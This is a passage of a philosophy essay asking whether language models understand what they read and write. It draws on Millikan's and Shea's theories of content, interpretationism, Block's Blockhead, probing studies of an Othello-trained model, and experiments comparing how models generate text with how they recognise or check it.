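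B's use of the line does not change what it means in English. On Millikan's theory of words, which Grindrod applied to language models, "delete" gets its function from its long history of use among speakers and hearers, and one more reader hardly changes that.

But B may also use features of the text that have no public meaning. Suppose a failing disk makes A retry each operation, and the retries fill A's prompt with error messages, which make A's entries longer. Nothing in A uses the length of an entry to keep track of the disk. If B learned from feedback to move files to another disk after a run of long entries, the state that guided B would represent a failing disk. A would be in the same position as the oak, and B would have learned something from A's text that A had not grasped. This is the consumer view's clearest case of an interpreter having a content that the generator lacks, but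 the case does not depend on what A's sentences say.

To know what the sentences say, one has to know what A's and B's hidden states represent, and finding that the states are alike is not enough. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss a finding that large models with different designs and training data come to organise their hidden states in similar ways, so that two inputs that produce similar states in one model tend to do so in another. Huh and colleagues (2024) suggested that the models were converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that similar states need not be about the same things, or about anything, because each state correlates with too many things for correlation alone to settle its content. They think its content also depends on how downstream parts of the model use it. They attribute this emphasis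 on downstream consumers to Shea, although it fits Millikan better.

They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which argued that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches and found that much of the similarity disappeared after allowing for this. So if A and B had similar hidden states at the word "copy", that alone would not show that both were representing the last good backup.

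Researchers can test whether a model uses a state. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes an example in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's hidden states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The states therefore carried information about the board, as tree rings do about past weather, but the model might not have been using it. So the researchers altered the states to fit a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. Later parts of the model were evidently using the states, and needed them to represent the squares correctly in order to predict legal moves.

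Researchers could run a similar experiment on B by altering the state that seems to mark the old copy as needed and checking whether B then deletes the file. A positive result would be good evidence that B uses that state in its decision, but it would not establish that B understands the log.

### The thermostat

A heating system controlled by a thermostat is a consumer too. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heating. The heating does its job only if the room is cold when the strip bends, so the bent strip represents a cold room. If someone holds an ice cube against the strip in a warm room, the strip misrepresents the room as cold. Yet hardly anyone would say that the heating understands the strip.

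A defender of the consumer view can accept this, because the view is a theory of content, and Shea says explicitly that consumers may do no more than react. The objection counts against anyone who infers from B's role as a consumer that B understood. It also suggests the theory may attribute content too readily. The hypothalamus releases the hormone vasopressin when the blood is too concentrated, and the kidneys respond by retaining water. The hormone meets Millikan's conditions for a representation, but calling it one seems to add nothing to the chemical explanation.

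One could require the consumer to be able to act independently of the sign. An ant that smells an alarm signal runs towards its source, but it can also run for other reasons, whereas a gunpowder charge only explodes when a spark touches it. This requirement separates ants from gunpowder, and perhaps from kidneys, but it doesn't separate B from the crude script, because the script can also delete or keep files for reasons unrelated to the log.

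### Whether training confers functions

Millikan's consumers have their functions because of their history. *In Defense of Proper Functions* insists that a thing's present dispositions do not settle its function. In Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a living person. The copy would behave like the original, but since it has no history, Millikan's theory implies that none of its states represents anything.

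The Swampman case has an analogue for models. A random number generator could in principle produce a file identical to B's weights, and the accidental model would process A's log just as B does. If B's states have content and the accidental model's do not, two systems running the same program differ in content. Supporters of the consumer view would then agree with Searle that running a program is not enough for content, as those who made the robot reply did.

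Whether the real B has the right kind of history depends on whether training resembles selection. Goldstein and Levinstein think it does, because training keeps the weight settings that reduce the model's errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. They acknowledge that mutations are random while training changes each weight in the direction that lowers the error, but they argue that both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Shea's definition supports them, because it allows learning from feedback to stabilise a function by itself, whether or not the learning works by trial and error. On his view, even Swampman would begin to acquire contents once he started to learn.

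B did not learn anything that night, and A's exact sentence may never have appeared in its training data. Millikan's account of derived functions offers an explanation of how a new state can still have a function. A chameleon may turn a colour that no chameleon has been before, and the colour still has the function of hiding it, because that is the function of the mechanism that produced it. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that theories of selected functions need functions of this kind, which also help to explain how a representation can have a new content. A state that B computes from a new sentence could likewise get its function from the mechanisms that training built.

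It is harder to say what that job is. Shea points out that general-purpose learning gives its products only vague functions. If someone learns the pattern of a loon's song just by hearing it, nothing in the learning settles whether the new state is supposed to track loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound. Training a model to predict text is about as general as learning gets. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a means to predicting words, as when a grasp of physics helps to predict a physics textbook. This is plausible, but a model is rewarded for correctly predicting the events described in a text whether the text is a novel about a failed backup or a true report of one. So this stage of training can give B states that track the content of a text, which is a large part of what a reader needs, but those states have a much weaker connection to actual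 disks.

Other kinds of training could strengthen the connection. If B's developers had also had it manage practice computers and rewarded it when the needed files survived, its success would have depended on real files, and the content of its states could have too. The company that installed B also gave it a job, but Shea sets designed functions aside in explaining original content because they depend on the designers' intentions. If B's functions came only from its owners' purposes, it would have only derived content, like the soft-drink machine in Panama.

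### Generators as consumers

If the user of a sign fixes its content, the case that A's states have content may be as strong as the case that B's do, because A uses signs while it writes. Its later layers use what its earlier layers compute, and it reads its own words as it writes. If A's job is to keep an accurate log, the state that leads it to write "do not delete the old copy" serves its function only if the old copy is still worth keeping.

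One reply draws on Shea, who doubts that each layer of a system can be treated as the consumer of the layer below. A layer's output is just another representation, and it is unclear what would count as success without assuming that this output already has content. But the same doubt applies to B's layers. B's chain ends in a command that keeps or deletes a file, and A's ends in a log entry that is accurate or not. If the files give B's states a definite content, the facts about the backup can do the same for A's.

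On the consumer view, the interpreter, B, has content that the generator, A, lacks only when the relevant feature of the text played no part in guiding A. Examples are the length of the entries and an improbable word that the sampling program drew. If A's processing used the feature in much the same way as B's does, either both have content or neither does.

### What understanding needs besides use

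Millikan's distinction between kinds of representation helps explain what a thermostat lacks. When a hen finds food, she calls, and her chicks come and eat. The call is descriptive because it can do its job only if there is food there, and directive because its job is to bring the chicks. Millikan calls signs that do both pushmi-pullyu representations. The call leads the chicks straight to action, without their first forming a belief about food and then working out what to do. The crude script responds to "do not delete" in much the same way.

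A purely descriptive representation requires more of its consumer, which must combine it with a goal through some form of inference before it is useful. It can therefore serve many goals. For example, an engineer who believes that the old copy is the only good one can use that belief to protect it, restore from it, or warn a colleague who is about to rely on the new one.

The forester can also tell when to stop relying on a sign. She knows that drought narrows a ring by slowing the tree's growth, so if she learns that caterpillars stripped the oaks one summer, she no longer takes that year's narrow ring as good evidence of drought. The receiver with two levers would keep treating the narrow ring as a sign of a dry summer until enough failures had retrained it. The forester grasps how the rings depend on the weather, which seems to be a large part of why we naturally say she understands them.

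B could have abilities like these. Its behaviour alone would give some evidence of them, but altering a single state inside B, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello model, would give better evidence. If changing the state that marks the old copy as the last good one changed whether B deleted it, which copy B chose to restore from and what B told a colleague, B would be using one representation for several purposes. If each of these behaviours depended on a different cue in the wording, B would be closer to a collection of scripts.

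## The view that one capacity serves both reading and writing

On this view, a language model that understands does so both when it reads and when it writes, because reading and writing draw on the same beliefs or the same inner representations. People normally use the same beliefs for both. If the engineer believes that the old copy is the last good one, she will leave it alone after reading A's log and mention it when she writes to a colleague about the full disk.

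B could still understand a line that A did not. B might be the more capable model, or A might have had the capacity but not used it, as when the sampling program drew an unlikely word. But on this view, no model can have the concept of a backup when it reads but lack it when it writes.

Some philosophers argue for such a capacity by asking which beliefs and desires would explain what models do. Others look for representations inside the models.

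### How attribution works

Interpretationism, which philosophers associate with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is a theory of what it takes to have beliefs and desires. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, a system has them if it behaves in sufficiently complex ways and attributing beliefs and desires to it best explains what it does. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. The system's internal workings are not directly relevant.

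Suppose B deletes forty temporary files but leaves the old copy, the largest file on the disk. The desire to free space explains the deletions but not the exception. The exception makes sense if B also wants a usable backup to survive and believes that the new one failed, and one can then predict that B would delete the old copy after a successful backup. No such explanation is needed for the crude script, because the rule "it skips the file whenever the log contains 'do not delete'" predicts everything it does, including mistakenly deleting the file when the log contains "please keep" instead.

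A single action never settles what a system believes. B might have kept the copy because it thought the file was worthless and wanted to fill the disk. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker therefore defined belief and desire together. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. An observer has to look at the rest of B's behaviour, including what it writes, to choose between the two explanations. If B kept the copy but wrote in its log that the file was worthless, the observer would have to find beliefs that fit both facts, or conclude that B had no settled belief. Interpretationism leads to a single capacity because the observer attributes one set of beliefs to explain everything the system does, whether it is reading or writing.

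Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models behave in the right way. Most models can act only by producing text, but that doesn't rule out beliefs, since a person who lived entirely online would still have them. Coding agents also break a goal into steps, test their work and change the plan when a step fails. A more serious problem is that a small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. Perhaps every conversation creates a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the differences. They leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

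If A and B are separate agents that run on the same weights, they could hold different beliefs about last night's backup, as two colleagues could. They would still share the ability to think about backups, and only that ability has to serve both reading and writing.

Goldstein and Levinstein also cite an experiment in which models switched roles in the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. An early ChatGPT model made higher offers as proposer after it had played the responder. Playing the responder first did not change its successor's offers, but the successor asked for less as responder after it had played the proposer. So experience in one role affected behavior in the other, though in a different direction for each model.

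### People who attribute minds and machines that read

In interpretationism, the "interpreter" is someone who explains a system's behaviour by attributing mental states to it. Calling this person an attributor avoids confusion with a machine that interprets text. B can interpret A's line without attributing anything to A, but it can also act as an attributor, for example by writing in a summary, "A believes that the backup failed."

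Interpretationism does not require an attributor to be human. Whether A has beliefs depends on whether they best explain its behaviour, not on whether anyone has attributed them to it. B's statement about A is therefore correct or incorrect in the same way as the engineer's would be. This also avoids a regress in which A has beliefs only if B attributes them, and B can attribute them only if some third system attributes beliefs to B.

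It is harder to say for whom the explanation must be best. A machine that could compute A's next word directly from A's weights might not need to attribute beliefs to A, while people still would. If "best" means best for creatures with human limits, people have a special role in attributing beliefs after all.

B's attribution is weak evidence that A believes anything. B learned to write from texts in which people who reported a failed backup nearly always believed that it had failed, so it would probably write "A believes" whether or not A believed anything. A judgment of this kind is good evidence only if the one making it has a good record of such judgments, and one recent argument relies on the claim that people have an excellent record.

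### From a conversation to a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, begin with what anyone can observe in a conversation with ChatGPT. It understands questions and answers them, makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and a user replies that Gareth Evans did, it acknowledges the error and revises its answer. They then add a premise about how mental features go together:

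- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how their meanings combine.
- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them.
- Anything that answers a question performs an action, and so has intentions and goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

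They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with people, though they set aside whether it is conscious. They treat behaviour as strong evidence of a mind but, unlike interpretationists, do not claim that having a mind consists in behaving in a certain way.

When ChatGPT answers a question, it both reads and writes. If it has to know what "capital" means to understand a question about France, it presumably still knows this when it writes "Paris is the capital". That step could be resisted by what Cappelen and Dever call an "atomist", someone who grants a model one mental feature and refuses to infer any others. Their atomist, Adam, agrees that Claude has answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that teachers set tests because correct answers are evidence of knowledge, and that without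 knowledge Claude's continued success would look like a fluke.

That is a fair reply to Adam, who gives no reason for stopping where he does. But Claude might have stored the sentence about Madrid, which would be neither knowledge nor luck. The links in the list also hold among people partly because of how people learn and use language. If models regularly understood terms they could not use, we would have a reason to reject the inference for models in particular. Cappelen and Dever could accept this in principle, because they regard the links as defeasible.

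Cappelen and Dever defend their starting point by arguing that people are extremely good at detecting minds. Hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object, and they would put the success rate well above 99 per cent. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that gave canned replies, fooled some people, but not for long. A vice-president who didn't know he was talking to a program responded "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

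This record is limited because the minds people detected belonged to people and animals, and the mindless things were mostly silent. Perhaps people are good at recognising people, and infer the mind from that. Cappelen and Dever raise this worry and answer that audiences readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very unfamiliar bodies. But the author of a story decides whether the creature has a mind, so there is no independent check on the audience's judgment. Success in judging people, animals and silent objects is therefore weak evidence that people can judge a machine that learned to write as they do.

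### Blockhead

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that would converse perfectly without any intelligence. There are only finitely many sensible typed conversations of a fixed length, say an hour. Block imagines programmers who write a reply to every possible opening by asking what his aunt Bertha would say, then do the same for everything that anyone might type next, until the hour is up. They put the results in a table that pairs every possible conversation so far with one reply. The machine finds the current conversation in the table and prints the reply beside it.

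This machine, now usually called Blockhead, would do as well as Aunt Bertha on any subject, but Block thought it was obviously not intelligent. Its programmers had done all the thinking behind its replies in advance. He concluded only that some inner structures do not produce intelligence, however good the behaviour is, not that intelligence requires one particular structure. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had made a similar objection in 1956 to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's.

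Blockhead uses the same lookup table for reading and writing. It could explain A's log line, answer questions about it or write a better one. So even if a single mechanism served both roles in a model, that alone would not show that the model understood anything.

An interpretationist can accept that Blockhead has beliefs, since attributing them would predict its replies for the whole hour, but few people will find that attractive. A better answer is that the programmers' beliefs explain the replies better than any beliefs of Blockhead's would. The replies make sense because the programmers wrote down what they believed, just as a letter makes sense because of what its author thought. This seems right, but it makes the machine's history and workings relevant to whether it has a mind, which interpretationism was supposed to avoid.

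The interpretationist can also point out that nobody could build Blockhead. If there were 1,000 sensible things to type at each of 20 turns, the table would need an entry for each of

$$1000^{20} = 10^{60}$$

possible conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any real machine that converses so well must be doing something else. Cappelen and Dever give a more general reply. If we see Jones holding a knife over a corpse, we have strong evidence that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility of an innocent explanation does not weaken it. In their view, Blockhead and the Chinese room likewise show only that good conversation could be misleading evidence, as everyone already knew.

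This rules out the complete table, but not a more modest machine that has stored a huge number of patterns from its training text and matches new prompts to the nearest ones. Such a machine is possible, and some critics think language models are much like it. Researchers have to look inside the models to find out whether these critics are right.

### Tests for inner representations

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation and look for evidence that models meet each. They rely most heavily on the model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves.

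| Condition | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Inner states carry information about the world | A probe could tell the colour of each Othello square from the model's hidden states |
| The states affect what the system does | Altering those states changed the moves that the model predicted |
| Reasoning with them resembles ordinary reasoning | In deciding whether something was a mop, GPT-4, like people, gave more weight to its structure and use than to why somebody made it |
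| Relations among the states mirror relations in the world | After examples of "north" and "east" in a grid, GPT-3 could also label south and west |
| Something like natural selection produced them | Training keeps the settings that reduce a model's errors |

The tests with mops and compass directions measured only answers, so they give less direct evidence about inner states than the work on Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, but they think language models meet them to a much greater degree.

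Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks directly whether models use representations or only look things up. He proposes four conditions that are sufficient together. An inner state *R* represents a feature *z* if it carries information about *z*, if the system can exploit that information, if doing so enables it to behave robustly with respect to *z*, and if *R* plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. "Robustly" means that the behaviour survives small changes in the circumstances. The information is the amount by which knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *z*:

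$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

Here *H*(*z*) measures how uncertain *z* is beforehand, and *H*(*z* | *R*) measures how uncertain it remains once *R* is known. The oak's rings carried information about the summer in this sense. Any value above zero meets the first condition, so the other conditions have to exclude most cases. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but someone who could only use it to mop up milk could not exploit that information.

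A look-up table can return only what someone has put into it. Yetman therefore gives weight to a part of the Othello study in which the researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of the training data. Othello has four possible opening moves, and they removed every game that began with one of them. Tested on the full range of games, the model made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, against 99.99 per cent for a model trained with nothing left out. A table made from the training games would have had no entries for the missing ones.

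He draws the same conclusion from an experiment on colour by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a text-only GPT model sixty pairs of colour names and numerical colour codes from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they paired names and codes at random. They then rotated the colour space, which gave each colour a new code but preserved the distances between colours. These new pairs were probably not in the model's training data, but it still scored 36 per cent. That is far from mastery, though the scoring was strict and would have marked "wine" wrong if the expected answer was "dark red".

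### Why looking inside helps with Blockhead

Generalising to new cases is not enough to establish representation. Yetman illustrates this with a driver called Maha, who reaches her children's school from a place she has never started from before. She may have used a map, but she could also have got there by trying every road, or through a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school.

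Blockhead is an extreme case of the same problem. Its table contains every conversation, so there is nothing to leave out, and no test of its answers would reveal how it works. Altering one entry in the table would reveal it, because one reply would change and all the others would stay the same. By contrast, when Neel Nanda and colleagues changed the Othello model's state for a single piece from "yours" to "mine", its predictions changed to match, so one state was guiding many possible moves according to what it represented. An argument based on results like this doesn't depend on the claim that good conversation is sufficient for a mind, so Blockhead is not a counterexample to it.

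Cappelen and Dever do not think their conclusion should depend on such work. If researchers find a part of an image model that responds most strongly to pictures resembling a dog's snout, the researchers are the ones calling the picture a snout, and something more is needed for the part to represent snouts. They also doubt that a model needs a detectable inner step for every step of its reasoning. A speaker might use rough shortcuts to produce sentences and still follow the rules of grammar, because a community that keeps those rules has corrected the shortcuts.

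The snout objection works against anyone who merely labels a picture. It is weaker when researchers change a state and the behaviour changes exactly as they would expect from the label. The point about grammar is fair, because failing to find an inner state proves little. But if a store of remembered sentences, suitably corrected, can count as following rules, it is harder to say what is wrong with Blockhead.

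Showing that a model represents something is also not enough to show that it believes it. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. The probes did well on the original kinds of statements but poorly on negated versions, so they had apparently detected something that usually went with truth. Yetman takes no position on whether models' representations amount to beliefs or understanding. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for representation is strong but that belief remains an open question.

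### Whether the same representations serve both roles

A model's design gives some reason to expect that it uses the same representations to read and to write, although it could have representations that it uses only when reading. The same weights process every token, whoever wrote it, and the hidden states that a model computes from a text also determine what it writes next. The Othello model, for example, builds a representation of the board from the moves it reads and uses it to produce the next move.

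According to Goldstein and Levinstein, researchers who traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, found that the same core features became active for a concept in English, French and Chinese. They also found that circuits specific to one language handled only the last step. A model of this kind seems to use the same concepts when it reads a French log and when it answers in English.

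But a model can have a representation available without using it. Late in a game of Othello, almost every empty square is a legal move, and Nanda and colleagues found that the model then often selected a move before it had computed the state of the board. Its representation of the board therefore didn't help it produce those correct moves. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a human counterpart, a person who pronounces French sentences from a phonetic script. That person has many beliefs, but none of them affect which words are spoken. So a model that represents backups has the capacity to write about them with understanding, but whether it did so on a given night depends on whether those representations guided the sentence.

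Researchers often take for granted that one capacity serves both reading and writing. Søgaard (2025) states this assumption explicitly in a footnote to *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, but gives no argument for it. He explains that having semantics can mean producing meaningful words, having meaningful inner states or understanding words, and then assumes that "generation and production" depend on the same semantic capacities. Generation and production are the same thing, so he presumably meant understanding and production.

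Whether one capacity serves both reading and writing matters to Søgaard's conclusion. He holds that models have both inferential semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to each other, and referential semantics, which concerns how text relates to the world. Part of his evidence for the inferential kind is that models do well at judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two words are synonyms. These tasks mainly test reading, so if reading and writing relied on different abilities, good scores would be weak evidence that a model understood its own sentences.

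### Failures that should go together

If one capacity serves both reading and writing, a gap in it should appear in both. Suppose a model confuses an incremental backup, which saves only what has changed, with a full one. It should then misuse the term in the logs it writes and misread it in the logs it receives.

On this view, a model should get mostly the same items wrong in reading and writing. Its scores in the two roles may still differ, because composing an explanation can be harder than recognising a good one, multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses, and the sampling program can spoil a sentence that the model was well placed to write. Suppose a test covers 100 technical terms, equally difficult in themselves, and a model misuses 20 when writing and misunderstands 20 when reading. About 4 terms should appear in both groups if the two abilities are unrelated, but nearly all 20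 should if they are one ability and the test measures it well.

If one capacity serves both reading and writing, then altering a model's internal representation of an incremental backup should disrupt both what it writes about such backups and how it interprets what others write about them. This view would be hard to reconcile with a model that regularly explained a term correctly but failed to recognise clear examples of it.

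## Whether models can write what they cannot understand

People treat writing as evidence of understanding. If the engineer had written the log entry herself, her colleagues would expect her to know which copy she meant and why nobody should delete it. If one capacity serves both reading and writing, a language model should also understand what it writes. Since 2023, several research groups have tested this by giving a model a writing task and a matching reading task. Some found that models wrote better than they read, and others found the reverse.

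### Comprehension and production in people

Young children understand many words before they can say them, and language learners can usually read a newspaper in their new language well before they can write an article for one. Similarly, people who cannot recall a name often recognise it in a list. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) cites theories in which recall and recognition depend on related but partly distinct processes. Comprehension may also draw on production. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) mentions the P-chain, a psycholinguistic framework in which a listener's production system helps predict what comes next.

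When people produce words they don't understand, they are copying, as when someone pronounces French from a phonetic script. It is much rarer for a person to write new and apt text on a subject without being able to answer simple questions about it.

### GPT-4 as a writer and a reader

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, begin with the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." As a claim about reading this is too strong, because most people understand novels that they could not have written. West and colleagues were interested in the converse, that people understand what they can create. They took this to be roughly true of people, citing research on expertise, and suspected that it was false of models. Their hypothesis concerns any task *t*, where *g* measures how well someone writes and *u* how well they understand:

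$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \implies u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon$$

If a person and a model write equally well, the person should understand better, by more than a reasonably large margin ε. The comparison with people matters because writing a summary and choosing one are different tasks, and a model could score differently on them just because one is harder.

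West and colleagues first tested whether a model that could write a good answer could also choose one. They used 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers, and crowd workers judged whether these were acceptable. The models also had to pick the right answer from a set of candidates. For the human scores, the workers judged the human-written answers that came with the datasets and did the choosing task themselves.

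On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing and lost to them at choosing, and on 7 both models did. This is fairly good evidence that the models had a different balance of abilities from people, but the people who wrote the datasets' answers were not the workers who did the choosing, so nobody measured whether a person who writes as well as GPT-4 also chooses better.

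Some of the human answers were also easy to beat. In one example, the question is why Austin goes to a bar for a drink after a rough day at work. The dataset's answer is "Settle down", while the model wrote two sentences about relaxing, escaping stress and finding company. When workers compared answers directly, they often preferred GPT-4's, for reasons including its length and more elegant style.

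West and colleagues then made the wrong options harder to rule out. GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the wrong options were summaries of unrelated documents, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly mistaken. People remained accurate on the harder version. In the log example, a subtly mistaken summary might say that the old copy had failed and that nobody should delete the backup.

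The 19 per cent figure is oddly low. A model that missed the errors entirely should do about as well as guessing, which would give 20 per cent with five options and more with fewer. Unless there were more than five options, something must have drawn GPT-4 towards the wrong ones. It may have been their style, since GPT-4 had written them and a person had written the correct summary. West and colleagues produced the hard options by swapping names or similar details in the original document and having GPT-4 summarise the altered version. LLM judges sometimes prefer their own style. If GPT-4 did so here, it still failed to choose on the basis of content, but its score would be a poor measure of how much of the content it understood.

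In the second test, the models answered questions about their own text. For example, a model wrote an article to fit a given summary and then had to choose the best summary of that article. West and colleagues used only texts that people had judged correct. Both models often answered incorrectly, and human readers answered questions about the same texts more accurately.

West and colleagues found that people answered questions about GPT-4's texts better than GPT-4 did. They did not measure how well people answer questions about their own writing, but assumed they would do so almost perfectly. This is plausible for a short passage, though writers sometimes misread their own sentences because they know what they meant to say.

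Such answers can be hard to mark. In one example from the study, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" before one of them, an architect called Bob, sketches a two-storey house. When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 answered "once". West and colleagues count this as an error because Bob had been sketching designs for years, but a careful reader could defend the answer, since the story describes only one sketch of that house. The researchers chose examples that GPT-4 got wrong, so the examples don't show how often it failed.

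West and colleagues found an exception to their own hypothesis when they asked GPT-4 for text that met exact conditions, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. "We love soft sand on our beach after doing math" meets these conditions. Such a sentence takes planning to write but only counting to check, and GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its text met the conditions than at meeting them.

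West and colleagues suggest that models may write well without understanding because training rewards them for reproducing text and encourages understanding only where it helps them do so. Models have also seen so much writing that they can reuse existing solutions where a person would have to reason. Reading Wikipedia alone would take an average person more than 32 years. These explanations are reasonable, but the experiments don't test them.

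Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models read. The study remains useful for its design and for showing that we can't assume a model understands what it can write, as we usually can with people.

### Grading one's own examples

Tests of whether people understand a concept rely on questions that a person could hardly answer correctly without having grasped it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call these keystone questions and make the more general argument that models can answer them correctly without comprehending the concept. The title refers to the fake villages that, according to legend, Grigory Potemkin built to impress Catherine the Great. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this failure is pervasive and casts doubt on benchmarks that researchers widely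 trust.

Their work includes a test in which a model grades its own examples of a concept. Suppose someone asks a model for an example of an incremental backup, and it describes a job that copies only the files changed since the previous night. In a new conversation, the same model has to say whether this description is of an incremental backup. If it says no, it has contradicted itself, so at least one of its answers is wrong. Because the test needs no human score, it avoids the main weakness of comparisons with people.

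A contradiction doesn't reveal which answer was wrong, however. Suppose a model writes good examples 90 per cent of the time and grades correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. It will contradict itself when it rejects a good example or rightly rejects a bad one:

$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26$$

A model that wrote good examples 80 per cent of the time and graded correctly 90 per cent of the time would contradict itself as often as a model with those two figures reversed. Frequent contradictions therefore show that a model applies a concept unreliably, but someone else has to mark the examples to find out whether it writes better than it reads. A model can also be wrong without contradicting itself, as both of these models would be in the 2 per cent of cases where they wrote a bad example and then approved it.

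If models pass keystone questions and then misapply the concept, a good conversation is a less reliable sign of understanding. Cappelen and Dever argue that a model which answers a question must know what its words mean, though they accept that such links can fail. Mancoridis and colleagues in effect claim that these links often fail in models. If so, a correct answer to one keystone question would be weak evidence of understanding, and a tester would need to see the model use the concept in several ways.

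### When checking comes before producing

Davidson and colleagues studied how many times a fact must appear in training before a model can state it, and how many times before the model can recognise it. Researchers rarely know how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so the team invented 150 facts, for example that something called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari.

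They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on ten differently worded statements of each fact. After each pass, they tested the models on questions that were not in the training data. To test producing, they asked what cures the disease. To test checking, they proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, and in a separate prompt whether it was incorrect, so that a model could not score well just by agreeing.

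All eight models learned to check the facts before they could produce them. At some stages of training, a model checked answers well above chance but produced almost none. For most of the models, the gap between checking and producing narrowed during training. A general association between Hoibalbali and diseases would not explain these results, because the models did not start claiming that it cured malaria.

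Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more gradually and levelled off at a higher score. Larger models levelled off at a higher checking score than smaller ones. Forgetting therefore resembled learning in reverse, as it often does in people, who may recognise a name years after they can no longer recall it.

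In a third experiment, the researchers changed the facts by replacing the old answer in every training statement with a new one. The models soon produced only the new answer, but they accepted both answers as correct. For some facts this may not be a contradiction, since one drug, for example, can cure two diseases. But when a fact allows only one answer, it is hard to say what a model believes if it writes one answer and also accepts another. The models were never trained on statements that the old answers were false, so they had no direct reason to reject them.

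Davidson and colleagues tested whether this also happens in commercial models by asking about real events from 2002 to 2024 that had received different amounts of coverage. The questions covered closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. GPT 5.4 produced the right answer 45 per cent of the time and checked answers correctly 73 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65 and 83 per cent.

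These gaps look large, but guessing gives 50 per cent on the checking task and almost nothing on the other. Suppose a model knows a fraction *k* of the facts well enough to produce and check them, and guesses when it has to check the rest. Its checking score would be

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

| Model | Producing | Checking | Checking predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
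| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Apart from Nano, which did worse than guessing, the models scored almost exactly as expected if they could check only the facts they could produce and guessed on the rest. These averages are therefore not evidence that commercial models are better at checking facts than producing them. A gap may still exist for facts with moderate coverage. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced half the scores correctly, accepted 80 per cent of the true ones and rejected 88 per cent of the false ones. Its average in checking was 84 per cent, compared with the 75 per cent expected under the same assumption.

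The evidence from the invented facts is stronger, because the models could check answers even when they could produce hardly any. It also fits a finding by Song and colleagues, who saw no gap between checking and producing answers on a standard set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the model Song's team tested had been trained on those facts often enough for the gap to close.

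Checking an answer may require only a sense that two things go together. Davidson and colleagues asked models which song held a certain place in the US charts in a given week. The models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that place in a neighbouring week than if it was another song from the top ten. A person with a vague memory of the charts would make the same mistake. Recognising a fact this way is a real ability, but it falls well short of understanding a sentence that states the fact.

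### Verdicts that a model computes but does not write

A model that grades a text usually has to write its verdict, so a bad verdict could come from bad reading or from a failure to put a good reading into words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to separate these by looking at the hidden states of small models. (This is not the Li who led the Othello study.)

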